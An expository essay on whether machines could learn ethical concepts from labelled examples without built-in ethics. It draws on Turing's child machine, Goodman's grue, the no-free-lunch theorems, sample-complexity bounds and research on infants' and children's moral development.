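# Can a machine learn ethical concepts from examples, starting from a clean slate?

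## What would it mean to learn ethics from a clean slate?

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to build moral considerations into how machines make decisions. Researchers have long disagreed about where a machine's ethics should come from. A programmer can write principles into the machine, or a teacher can show it many examples of good and bad conduct and leave it to work out the difference. The most ambitious form of teaching begins with a clean slate, meaning a learning system that starts with no ethical concepts. An ethical concept here is an ability to sort conduct into good and bad, or right and wrong, in new cases as well as those in the lessons.

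Arguments about whether a machine could learn ethics from a clean slate easily go wrong because "clean slate" and "learning ethics" each have several meanings, and a claim that is true under one is often false under another.

### How a machine learns from examples

Suppose a teacher wants a machine to judge short descriptions of conduct. The teacher collects a few thousand descriptions and labels each with a verdict. "Ana borrowed a drill and gave it back on Sunday" is labeled "permissible", and "Ben borrowed a drill and sold it" is labeled "wrong". The machine contains many adjustable numbers, which together determine its verdict on each description. At first the numbers are random, and so are the verdicts. For each example, the training procedure compares the machine's verdict with the label and adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough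 rounds, the verdicts mostly match the labels. This is called supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, a related method, the machine acts instead of judging and receives a reward signal, and the procedure makes well-rewarded actions more likely.

Matching the labels is weak evidence of learning, since a machine could do it by storing the whole list. So the teacher holds some examples back and tests the machine on those. A learner's generalisation is how it treats cases it wasn't taught, and the examples alone never determine it. For example, the two drill stories fit the rule "return what you borrow", but they also fit "never sell a drill" and "Ana is good and Ben is bad". Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its examples equally well. It can come from the machine's design, its training procedure, or things it learned earlier.

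Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but does not yet behave as an assistant. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, and they do most of the deliberate shaping of its conduct at this stage. The last stage is deployment, when the model is released for real use. Drechsler and Plump (2026) point out in *Formal Raising* that this process is very different from an upbringing, because the model acquires broad abilities first and its makers work on its behaviour afterwards.

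The text used in pretraining is full of people blaming, excusing and praising one another, so a model is trained on a vast number of moral verdicts before its developers teach it anything on purpose. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, explains that it uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects the model to reason with human concepts by default, given how much human text it was trained on. A chatbot's good answers to moral questions are therefore poor evidence, taken alone, that labelled examples could teach ethics to a system that had none.

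### What the slate is clean of

A learner with no ethical concepts may still know plenty about a theft, such as who had the object before and after, and who was upset. It can remember, compare cases and spot regularities, but it doesn't sort these events into good and bad. In the main question, a "clean slate" means a learner that lacks only this sorting.

Other people picture a blank learner as one with no social feelings or drives, such as sympathy, discomfort at someone else's pain, or a wish for approval. Lacking these is different from lacking ethical concepts, since a creature could have all of those feelings and not yet have the concept of wrong. It is harder to say whether a creature could have the concept without the feelings. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, saw a possible advantage in starting without them, because much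 of human morality exists to hold selfish drives in check and a machine has only the drives its makers put in. But the same article lists emotions, a body and social skills among the things good moral judgement may depend on. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, left the question open and thought that only trying to build such machines would show how close to ethical behaviour they can get without feelings.

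A clean slate could also mean a learner with no inductive bias, which is a tendency to favour some generalisations over others. After seeing a thousand thefts labelled "wrong", such a learner would have no more reason to call the next one wrong than right. There is a mathematical proof that learning requires some bias, so a machine could not learn ethical concepts from a clean slate in this sense. That doesn't settle the main question, because a learner can have a bias, such as a preference for simple patterns, without having any ethical concepts.

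Aristotle drew a similar distinction: we are born with the capacity to acquire the virtues, not with the virtues themselves, and we develop them through habit. Berberich and Diepold (2018) quote this passage with approval in *The Virtuous Machine*, and their plan for a moral machine has the same two steps. Engineers first build in the capacity to form dispositions, then place the system in surroundings where it can learn good ones.

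### What the learner would have to achieve

Carla borrows a drill from her neighbour and promises to return it on Sunday. On Saturday she finds another person's name engraved on it and learns that the neighbour stole it from a house two streets away. Should she still return it to the neighbour?

The least a learner can do is repeat its teachers' verdicts. If the lessons included this story with the label "wrong to return it to the thief", the learner produces that label when it is given the story again. A written list of cases and verdicts would contain as much ethics. A learner that can only repeat has no verdict on Carla if its lessons contained only ordinary loans.

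Extending the verdicts correctly to new cases is a much bigger step. Suppose the lessons covered ordinary loans and ordinary thefts, but never a loan of something stolen. A learner that has the right concept will judge that the drill should go to its owner, whatever Carla promised. A learner that has picked up the rule "borrowed things go back to the lender" will tell her to return it to the neighbour, and that rule fits every loan in its lessons. Having an ethical concept, as defined above, means getting cases like this right. In practice, the correct verdict is the one the teachers would reach after thinking carefully about the new case, but careful teachers can disagree. For example, some would want Carla to speak to the neighbour first, while others would send her straight to the police.

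A further ability is to give reasons for a verdict and correct it in light of them. The reason in Carla's case is that the neighbour never had a good claim to the drill. If the owner had in fact sold it to the neighbour last year and forgotten, that reason would no longer hold, and a learner that grasped it would change its answer. The learner should also be able to question its own training examples and notice when one label conflicts with all the others. Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed judging machine intelligence by conversation, described how examiners check for this sort of grasp by asking follow-up questions to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, a machine defends the phrase "a summer's day" in its sonnet by saying that "a winter's day" would scan as well, but nobody wants to be compared to one. A weakness of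 this method is that the reason a learner gives, however fluent, may not be the one that produced its verdict.

The last part of learning ethics is being moved to act on one's moral judgments. A household robot in Carla's place, holding the drill, might judge the case perfectly and explain its judgment well, but still give the drill to the neighbour on Sunday because its training rewarded it for keeping neighbours happy. If a learner is moved by its verdicts, judging an act wrong affects what it does, even when doing the right thing is awkward or requires sacrifice. Askell and colleagues explicitly ask for this. By good values they mean "genuine care and ethical motivation", together with the practical wisdom to apply them.

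Much of the earlier work in machine ethics had a more modest goal. *Artificial morality* (2005) describes the field's main goal as building agents that act *as if* they were moral. Allen and colleagues describe a test of this, in which a judge reads pairs of descriptions of real actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with all identifying clues removed. The machine fails if the judge can identify it more often than chance. They admit that being indistinguishable from humans might be too low a standard. A record of past actions also doesn't show what the machine would do when nobody was recording them.

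People, too, can have some of these achievements without the others. Many honest people would take the drill to its owner but couldn't say why, while some very articulate people would keep it.

### Turing's child machine

The idea of teaching a machine instead of programming it goes back to the same 1950 paper, where Turing proposed it as a way to save labour. He guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to hold its own in conversation. He wrote roughly a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate might finish the job in fifty years if none of their work was discarded. He concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable."

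Turing reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He suggested writing a program for the child's mind, which ought to be far simpler, and educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The notebook still has some mechanism in it, and Turing proposed to find out how much was needed, and of what kind, by building a child machine, teaching it, seeing how well it learned, then altering the design and trying again. He likened this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, and hoped it would be faster.

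The teaching would use rewards and punishments, which Turing defined without reference to feelings. A punishment is a signal that makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward is one that makes them more likely to recur. Turing pointed out that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover a long poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. The pupil therefore also needs "unemotional" channels, above all a language in which the teacher can give orders.

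Turing was undecided about how much to build into the child machine. It could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of logic from the start. In the logical version, the machine sorts statements by their standing and automatically carries out any order it classes as well established. This design ensures that the machine acts on its verdicts, but the result is obedience. If the machine accepts that everything the teacher says is true, and the teacher says to do the homework, the machine does it without needing any view about whether it should.

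None of this was a proposal for moral education. The paper does include "tell right from wrong" in a list of things that people said a machine would never do, along with falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. Turing remarked that people usually offered no support for such claims, and he went on to discuss the strawberries and cream example but not the ethical one. The experimental evidence was also thin. Turing had taught one child machine "a few things", but by a method too unorthodox to count as a real success. He also observed, in a remark that has aged well, that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it. Drechsler and Plump see the whole scheme as a forerunner of present-day proposals to "raise" language models by including values in their training from the beginning.

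### Principles from the top, lessons from the bottom

By the early 2000s, researchers were studying machine ethics as a subject in its own right. Wallach, who worked on bioethics at Yale, and the philosopher Colin Allen divided the ways of building a moral machine into top-down and bottom-up, and later writers adopted this division. In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen define a top-down approach as one that takes an ethical theory specified in advance and works out what a program would need to implement it. The theory could be the Ten Commandments, the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws for fictional robots, or utilitarianism, under which an agent should do whatever produces the most welfare overall. A bottom-up approach uses a theory, if at all, only to specify the task. The system then finds its own way of doing the task through learning,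 development or simulated evolution.

People who favoured the top-down approach expected a machine whose standards anyone could inspect. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, add that because the theory stays fixed while the machine is in use, engineers can check the system against it before release. But Allen and colleagues object that moral principles often recommend incompatible actions, or none, and that a computer has no natural point at which to stop counting an action's consequences. Somebody also has to choose the theory, which means settling by decree a dispute that has occupied philosophers for three thousand years, by Wallach's count. Turing had already granted that no set of rules of conduct covers every eventuality, and even the rules for traffic lights don't cover a fault that shows red and green together.

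Proponents of the bottom-up approach hoped to build a machine that could handle situations its designers had not foreseen, and to avoid choosing an ethical theory. Wallach mentioned another attraction: once one system had learned ethics, engineers might copy its software instead of training every other system. But he also thought that learning and evolution would be slow and that nobody had a clear goal to set for them. Charisi and colleagues worry that a learned system is a black box that nobody can certify. Allen and colleagues thought that copying child development might be the most practicable route, but noted that this process does not reliably produce moral humans.

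Olson's more basic objection is that a purely bottom-up learner gets its norms entirely from its training, so it has no basis for rejecting what the people around it do. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, picked up vile opinions from people on Twitter, and Olson argues that every purely bottom-up learner has the same defect, including an earlier one of Olson's own. This is a serious problem for starting from a clean slate, though the principles in a top-down machine depend just as heavily on whoever picked them.

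Wallach and colleagues expected that machines would eventually need both flexible learned responses and explicit principles to check them against. Something like that has happened. Askell and colleagues mostly favour judgement, which adapts to new situations, over clear rules, which are predictable and make violations easy to spot, but they keep a few absolute prohibitions. One of their reasons is that training a model on a narrow behaviour seems to affect how it behaves more broadly. A model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does the person no good, may learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping people. The old division between principles and learning has blurred here, since Anthropic writes its principles down and then trains them into the model.

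Charisi and colleagues doubt the claim that a bottom-up learner can stay neutral between moral theories. Somebody still has to decide which features of a case the machine takes in. Michael and Susan Anderson built a system that learned from pairs of actions, one more ethical than the other, with whole numbers representing how much harm, benefit or respect for autonomy each action involved. The machine extracted a rule from these pairs, but its designers chose the features. If a machine receives descriptions of consequences but never of motives, it won't learn that motives matter, however many labels it receives.

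## Can a learner with nothing built in generalise at all?

Suppose a machine's designers give it every feature of a case that could matter, including motives, and its teachers never mislabel anything. The machine still can't generalise from the cases it was taught to new ones without an inductive bias.

### Green emeralds and grue ones

The philosopher Nelson Goodman published the best-known version of the problem in 1954. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, so we expect the next one to be green too. Goodman then made up a rival word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future time and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue (paraphrased from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*). Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green, and the same observations support "all emeralds are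 green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first hypothesis predicts that an emerald first examined after that time will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a time. He introduced a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before that time and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to mention the time to define "green". The two vocabularies are symmetrical, and nothing in logic or grammar makes ours the right one.

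A moral version is easy to build. An act is "prewrong" if it is wrong and happens before the machine's release, or if it is permissible and happens afterwards. All the teachers' examples date from before the release, so every act they labelled "wrong" is also prewrong. A machine that had learned "prewrong" would pass every test its makers gave it before the release, but afterwards it would classify permissible acts as wrong and wrong acts as permissible.

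Goodman's own solution was that we prefer "green" to "grue" because people have a long record of making predictions with "green" and none with "grue". He called this entrenchment, and accepted that it describes what people do without proving that they are right to do it. It also does little to help a clean-slate learner, which has no record of making predictions with "wrong", even if it has one with "owner" or "pain".

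### A rule and its twin

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave an argument that fits machine learning more closely and needs no odd vocabulary. Suppose that ten yes/no features describe each act: whether it hurt someone, whether that person consented, whether it broke a promise, and so on. That makes 2^10, or 1,024, possible cases. A learner with no bias considers every possible rule for sorting these cases into wrong and permissible, and favours none. Each rule is a list of 1,024 verdicts, one for each case, so there are 2^1024 rules, a number with 309 digits.

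Suppose the learner has the correct labels for 1,023 of the 1,024 cases and must judge the last one. For any rule that fits those labels and calls the last case wrong, changing only that verdict gives another rule that fits them equally well and calls the case permissible. The rules that fit the labels therefore always split evenly over any unlabelled case, so an unbiased learner can only guess at the last case, even after seeing all the others.

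Such a learner can store verdicts and do nothing else, so it has no view on Carla and the stolen drill.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s, David Wolpert turned this sort of reasoning into a family of theorems, now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. The relevant one shows that all learning methods have the same average error on cases outside the training set, when the average is taken over every possible way of labelling the cases and each labelling has equal weight. With two labels, and every mistake counting the same, that average is exactly one half.

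Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example using bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. The learner knows whether each of six kinds is tasty and has to predict the other two. Each of those two can be tasty or not, so there are four possible cases. Any prediction is right about both kinds in one case, about only one kind in two cases, and about neither in one case, so a sensible method and a silly one get the same set of scores across the four cases.

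Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the example of cross-validation, which scientists often use to choose between learning methods. They try each method on examples held back from its training and keep the one that does best. Averaged over all possible problems, a scientist who kept the one that did worst would do just as well. So a teacher who holds back some of the drill stories as a test is already relying on an assumption about the world. Wolpert observes that nobody has managed to state this assumption formally and that nobody argues about it.

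How worrying this is depends on the equal weighting. Nearly all of the 2^1024 ways to label our acts have no pattern, so two thefts that differ only in the weather may get opposite verdicts. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite earlier critics who described such a world as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible", and it is unsurprising that all methods do equally badly there. Wolpert uses the equal weighting to compare methods, without claiming that we live in that world, and he thinks anyone who favours a method must argue that real problems suit it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert first had to justify the equal weighting, and I think their objection is enough to reject the strong slogan, "all algorithms are equivalent".

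A weaker result still holds without averaging. For any method that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly while another method does well. This rules out the strictest clean slate, but it does not show which bias a learner should have. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods are not designed to work from data alone. The user supplies a set of candidate rules along with the data, and the method does as well as it can with that set.

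### How many examples would be enough?

The set of rules a learner is able to consider is its hypothesis space, and a standard formula links the size of that space to the number of examples that will do:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here m is the number of labelled examples, |H| is the number of rules in the hypothesis space, and ln is the natural logarithm. The teacher chooses ε, the largest share of future cases the learner may get wrong, and δ, the acceptable risk that unrepresentative examples will cause the learner to exceed that share. Setting both to 0.05 means asking for at most 5% errors, with 95% confidence.

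University of Wisconsin–Madison lecture slides credit the derivation to Blumer and colleagues (1987). A rule is bad if it errs on more than a share ε of cases. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and all m examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

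If the learner can use only conjunctions of the ten features, its rules join conditions with "and", such as "wrong if it hurt someone and that person did not consent". A conjunction can require, forbid or ignore each feature, so there are 3^10, or 59,049, of them. The formula gives 20 × (10.99 + 3.00), or about 280 examples. If the learner can use any rule, there are 2^1024 possible rules. The logarithm of that number is about 709.8, so the formula gives 14,256 examples, nearly fourteen times the number of distinct cases.

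A learner may need far fewer examples than this second figure, because the formula can overestimate badly, according to Montana State University slides. If all 1,024 cases were equally common, a learner that only remembered its lessons would have met 95% of them after roughly 3,070 random draws, though it would again be storing verdicts rather than generalising.

Conjunctions can't express some ethical rules, such as "wrong if it hurt someone who did not consent, or if it broke a promise with no emergency to excuse it". If the learner may also use any pair of conjunctions joined by "or", there are at most 3^20 such pairs, and 500 examples are enough. This much richer set of rules needs only 220 more examples, so the bias that makes learning possible can be fairly loose.

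The guarantee holds only if the true rule is in the hypothesis space and the labels contain no errors, according to University of Washington slides on the same example. For ethics, these conditions matter more than the arithmetic. The Montana State slides give another formula for when they fail, with 1/(2ε²) in place of 1/ε. For conjunctions, it requires about 2,800 examples and guarantees only that the learner's error on new cases will exceed its error on the training examples by no more than five percentage points. Both formulas define an error as a disagreement with the labels, so if the teachers consistently mislabel some kind of act, a learner that copies their mistake is counted as correct.

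### Biases with no ethics in them

The most familiar general bias is simplicity, a preference for the shorter of two rules that fit the examples. Another is similarity, which means judging a new case the way the most similar known cases were judged. In *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks*, Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues (2018) compared two learners in a toy world where the best action always depended on which of several central points a situation was nearest to. Both learners fitted every example, but the one that compared situations with typical ones made fewer mistakes on other situations, as expected, because its bias matched how the toy world worked.

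Neural networks also have a bias, a preference for simple rules, although nobody wrote it in. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied a smaller version of our ten-feature problem, with seven yes/no features and 128 cases. They trained networks on 64 cases and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 rules fit any given set of 64 labels, and a learner that chose among these at random did no better than chance. An ordinary network did well when the true rule was simple and badly when it was very complex. The researchers then weakened the network's bias by spreading its starting numbers more widely. It still fitted the training cases perfectly, but it did much worse on new cases when the true rule was simple. They changed the bias and kept the training cases the same, so this is good evidence that the ordinary network generalised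 because of its bias.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found a similar preference in untrained language models. They measured the simplicity of a number sequence by the length of a short formula that generates it, and models with random weights already favoured the simple sequences. They also trained networks designed for images on tables of data about airline delays and online clicks, and showed that the networks still generalised. They argue that data from very different fields tend to be simple in the same broad sense, so one general preference for simplicity can work for many of them.

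An untrained language model has no ethical concepts, so it is a clean slate in the sense that matters for the main question. Mitchell's argument does not apply to it, because it has an inductive bias.

One way to tell a general bias from an ethical one is to teach a learner two rules of the same form. "Wrong if it hurt someone and that person did not consent" and "wrong if it happened outdoors and not on a Sunday" both require one feature and the absence of another. A learner with only general biases would find the two rules equally easy, and 280 examples would be enough to learn either. A learner with an ethical bias would learn the first rule faster, or resist learning the second. Human infants may have such a bias, but that is an empirical question that mathematics can't settle.

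### Simple rules and right rules

There is some reason to hope that a general bias towards simplicity will lead to the concept the teachers had in mind. A rule about harm and consent covers a huge number of acts in one line, while "prewrong" needs an extra clause about the release date. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) also gives a justification for preferring simplicity that doesn't assume the truth is simple. When a learner chooses from a limited set of rules, its score on the lessons is a reliable guide to its score on new cases. If the set contains no good rule, the score will probably be poor and the teacher will notice. If the set is rich enough to fit anything, a perfect score on the lessons is no evidence that the learner will do well on new cases. But the argument assumes that new cases come from the same source as the lessons, and in the "prewrong"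 example this assumption fails on launch day.

Simplicity also depends on the language in which the rules are written. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that one can always invent a programming language in which a favoured answer is a single character long. The same problem arises with "grue" and "bleen". If designers give a machine a language with a short word for "unfair", rules about unfairness become simple and the machine will find them quickly, but the language then contains some ethics and the slate is no longer clean. Without that word, the machine has to build unfairness out of other concepts, and a cruder rule may be shorter than one about unfairness.

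Crude rules often do well for a while. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably rests on superficial features that happen to work in the training examples. For instance, if most of the wrong acts in the examples involve shouting, a learner might settle on the rule "wrong if someone shouts". The paper recommends being suspicious of simple solutions to hard problems, which presumably include ethics.

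Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is more troubling. They consider a machine that tries to work out what a person values by watching what the person does. Behaviour depends on both a person's values and how well the person pursues them. Someone who wants to be healthy and plans sensibly will act just like someone who wants to be ill and always picks the action that serves that aim worst. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the second explanation is about as simple as the first, and that some absurd explanations, such as that the person values nothing and follows a fixed routine, are simpler than the sensible one. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the machine needs assumptions about what people value or how rational they are, and it can't get these from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

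The result doesn't carry over directly to a machine that learns from labelled examples, because a label is a verdict, which behaviour alone doesn't supply. But labelling stories is also behaviour, and a learner could treat the labels as evidence of what is wrong or of what its teachers call wrong. The two concepts fit the labels equally well if the teachers never make mistakes, but "what my teachers call wrong" fits better if they sometimes do, because it covers the mistakes too. A preference for simple rules might still favour "what is wrong" if the mistakes were random and hard to describe, but would be less likely to if they followed a pattern, as prejudices do. The problem also arises in practice, where researchers have trained models on identical examples and found that the models ended up with different values.

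### Proofs of moral behaviour

Shaw and colleagues concluded that one could, in theory, prove that a machine would learn to act morally. They treat moral behaviour as a function that takes in a situation and returns an action. In their example, the situation is an epidemic with a given death rate and contagiousness, and the actions include isolating patients and giving an unsafe vaccine. If they have a suitable hypothesis space and as many correct examples as they like, they can use the same formula as above to calculate how many examples are enough to keep the error small.

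Most of the difficulty is in those two conditions. In the epidemic, the best action is the one that minimises deaths, so somebody settled the moral question before the learning began. Shaw and colleagues accept that a proof has to be relative to some ethical theory. They also concede that although neural networks seem to favour naturally occurring patterns, this tendency is "far too vague to make any guarantees" about moral actions. The formula can treat a network as a finite set of rules, one for each setting of its adjustable numbers, but a network with a billion such numbers, each stored in 16 bits, would need about 222 billion labelled examples at the 5% settings. Real networks learn from far fewer, but this proof doesn't cover them when they do. Shaw and colleagues admit that finding the right model and enough examples may be harder than writing the moral rules by hand.

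Even a successful proof would guarantee less than it seems to. An error rate of 5% is an average over cases like those in the lessons. If loans of stolen goods make up one case in a hundred, a learner can get every one of them wrong and stay well within the limit. Calling a murder permissible also counts as one error, the same as misjudging the loan of a drill. A teacher could demand a much smaller ε, or give serious cases more weight, but would first have to decide which cases are serious. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), which treats alignment as people and machines reaching agreement, similarly concludes that nobody can guarantee efficient alignment across all tasks, so people have to choose which ones matter most.

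As a fallback, Shaw and colleagues propose connecting many learning machines so that each adjusts its moral principles towards those of the others. The machines provably converge if they communicate often enough, but the principles they converge on may be wrong. The formula comes from research on coordinating networks of machines and would work equally well for agreeing on a direction of travel. A refinement lets each machine give more weight to others that seem to be acting morally, but it judges this by its own current principles. Machines that started with the same prejudice would therefore reinforce it in one another.

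## What do children start with, and what do they learn from examples?

Children are the only learners known to have started with no moral judgements and ended up with a full set. Like anything that generalises, they must have some inductive bias, but it is unclear whether they are born with a few ethical concepts or only with feelings and general ways of learning, from which the concepts develop later.

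Either way, children have to learn many of the rules they grow up with, because these differ from place to place. In *Moral Learning*, Nichols (2026) gives the example of marrying a first cousin, which is forbidden in parts of Korea but allowed in Saudi Arabia. In parts of south India, you may marry your mother's brother's child but not your mother's sister's child.

### Crying at crying

In 1971 the psychologist Marvin Simner played four recorded sounds to babies about three days old: another newborn crying, a five-month-old crying, a computer-made synthetic cry, and white noise at the same volume. The babies cried notably more at the newborn's cry than at the others, and at least two other research groups later got the same result. Many psychologists see this contagious crying as the beginning of empathy.

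It could also be a reaction to a nasty noise. White noise is less grating than a cry, so comparing the two doesn't rule this out, and in one later experiment two-year-olds reacted about equally to crying and to white noise matched to it. Vreden, Renner and colleagues (2025), in *Contagious Crying Revisited*, ran a better test with 313 infants in Uganda and England. The infants heard a minute each of crying, laughing, babbling, and an artificial siren that rose and fell in volume the way crying does. A thermal camera recorded the temperature of their noses, which changes with emotional arousal. It changed more during the crying than during the siren or the babbling, and the infants' behaviour also showed a stronger reaction to the crying than to the siren. That is good evidence against the noise explanation, but these infants were ten or eleven months old and had had plenty of time to learn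 what crying means.

Heyes (2019), in *Is morality a gadget?*, thinks that even newborns learn contagious crying, and that they learn it from their own cries. A baby hears itself cry while it is upset, and after a few days the sound alone may be enough to upset it. As evidence, Heyes cites Simner's finding that newborns cried more at recordings of their own crying than at another baby's, which would be odd if they were responding to someone else's distress. But *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos* reports the opposite pattern in the early experiments, with newborns crying sooner at other babies' cries than at their own. As long as this disagreement is unresolved, contagious crying is weak evidence for an inborn concern for others.

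In 1981 Hay, Nash and Pederson watched how six-month-olds responded when another baby began to fuss. Few became upset themselves. They tended to look at the other baby with a sober expression, and often leaned towards it or touched it. Toddlers in ordinary surroundings can be less responsive. *The typical and atypical development of empathy* describes children under three who mostly ignored a crying classmate.

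Monkeys have a similar aversion to distress. In 1964 Jules Masserman's team trained rhesus monkeys to pull a chain for food, then changed the apparatus so that pulling it also shocked a monkey in a nearby cage, making it shriek. Several of the trained monkeys stopped pulling and went hungry. Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, doubts that this was kindness. A shriek usually means danger, and the hungry monkeys may have been afraid of being shocked themselves. Rats also stop pressing a lever for food when another rat gets a shock, though they soon start again.

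Even if the monkeys were being kind, the experiment doesn't show that they had an ethical concept. A monkey that thought it wrong to shock others should also object when another monkey pulls the chain. Prinz counts a response as moral only if it includes blaming oneself for doing the act and blaming other people when they do it, and Masserman's experiment didn't test for blame.

A 2007 experiment seemed to show that infants prefer those who help others to those who hinder them. Hamlin and colleagues showed babies of six to ten months a circle with googly eyes that tried to climb a hill. A triangle pushed it up, or a square pushed it down, and afterwards the babies were more likely to reach for the triangle. If infants have this preference even when they aren't involved, they may already distinguish between kinds of conduct. Five years later, however, critics pointed out that the circle bounced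 attractively at the top of the hill and was in a collision at the bottom, so the babies may have preferred whichever shape they saw with the bouncing. According to Heyes, other laboratories had found the preference in only 37% of their experiments by 2018.

The evidence is therefore much better for early feelings than for early ethical concepts, and a newborn may well be a clean slate.

### Kicking a stranger and wearing pyjamas

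By about age three, children not only sort conduct into allowed and forbidden but also distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and others separate the two kinds of rule with three tests: whether breaking the rule is serious, whether it is wrong because it hurts someone, and whether it would still be wrong if an authority permitted it. Kicking a stranger meets all three, while going to the office in pyjamas is not very serious, hurts nobody, and becomes acceptable if the boss permits it. These researchers report that people draw the distinction across cultures, religions and social classes.

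The philosopher Susan Dwyer used this finding to argue that part of morality is innate. Her argument, which Prinz reconstructs, copies one that Noam Chomsky made about grammar:

1. Children between two and three already treat moral and conventional rules differently.
2. Nobody explains the difference to them, and their parents punish breaches of both.
3. Parents around the world bring up their children in very different ways, yet the children end up with the same distinction.
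4. General learning abilities could not extract the distinction from such poor evidence.
5. So children must have an inborn capacity, specific to morality, that supplies it.

John Mikhail and Marc Hauser make a similar argument from a different distinction. Most people say that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most also say that the bystander may not push a large person off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Lopez (2018) explains in *Learning Moral Rules* that these verdicts fit the doctrine of double effect, under which harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. To follow the doctrine, a person has to keep track of ends, means, side effects and acts such as battery. Hardly anyone teaches children to do this, so Mikhail concludes that they have an innate moral faculty that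 allows them to acquire a "moral grammar". If Mikhail or Dwyer is right, children do not start from a clean slate, so their success gives us little evidence about whether a machine could learn ethical concepts starting from one.

Prinz disputes Dwyer's second premise. In studies, parents tend to use force or talk about rights when a child hurts someone, whereas they reason with the child and talk about social order when the child breaks a convention. Researchers have seen such differences in Japan and India too. Prinz watched four children of about eighteen months at a party and noticed that their parents got angry when one child harmed another, but never over manners. Children also learn the difference from other children, who tease a child for wearing pyjamas to school and hit one who starts fights.

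This is a strong reply, but the studies Prinz cites observed parents of three-year-olds, and the children in Dwyer's argument draw the distinction by that age or earlier. Prinz presumes that parents behave the same way with younger children, and his only support for this is the party.

Dwyer could also answer that children know axe murder and embezzlement are wrong without ever having been punished for either. Prinz responds that adults tell children not to hurt people, and that this simple rule already covers axe murder. Prinz predicts that children will guess adult opinion badly where no simple rule is available, as with sexual morality. Prinz knows of no moral generalisation that children make without enough instruction to explain it, and challenges nativists to name one.

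The three tests also don't match what people ordinarily call moral. Taking the last cookie without offering to share it is wrong but not very serious. Going to work naked is serious, even though it breaks only a convention. Some Jews believe they must keep their dietary laws only because God commanded it, so for them a moral rule depends on an authority. If the line between moral and conventional rules is this blurred, Dwyer's argument has less to explain.

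One child came close to growing up without moral teaching. In 1799 a boy of about twelve, later named Victor, came out of a French forest where he had apparently lived alone, and a young doctor called Itard took charge of him. Itard tested whether Victor had a sense of justice by seizing him after two hours of good work and dragging him towards the closet where he was confined as punishment. Victor, who usually accepted punishment, fought back and bit him. Itard was delighted and took this as proof that Victor had a sense of justice. Prinz points out that Itard had already spent a long time punishing Victor for stealing, and that even rats can turn violent when they are punished instead of getting a reward they expected.

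### What parents say, and what they leave out

Prinz thinks children build moral rules out of emotions that evolved for other purposes. A punishment frightens or saddens the child, who comes to associate the bad feeling with the act, and with further development the feeling turns into guilt and blame. A rat learns to avoid the electrified corner of its cage through the same kind of associative learning.

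Nichols, in the book *Rational rules*, objects that children don't have to discover a rule like "respect your elders" through painful experience, because a parent can tell them. A child who accepts what other people say, which is called testimony, can learn a rule about something that no one in the household has experienced. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, agrees but thinks experience also matters. Parents say "don't lie" but rarely list the exceptions. Children find out about white lies when they notice that nobody gets punished for them and that being told one doesn't hurt much.

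Testimony can also leave out how far a rule extends. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites recorded conversations in which young children rarely heard explicit moral instruction, and what they heard was mostly "no!" and "don't!". That puts the child in much the same position as the machine with the drill stories, and in one respect a worse one, because parents seldom point out what is *not* against the rules.

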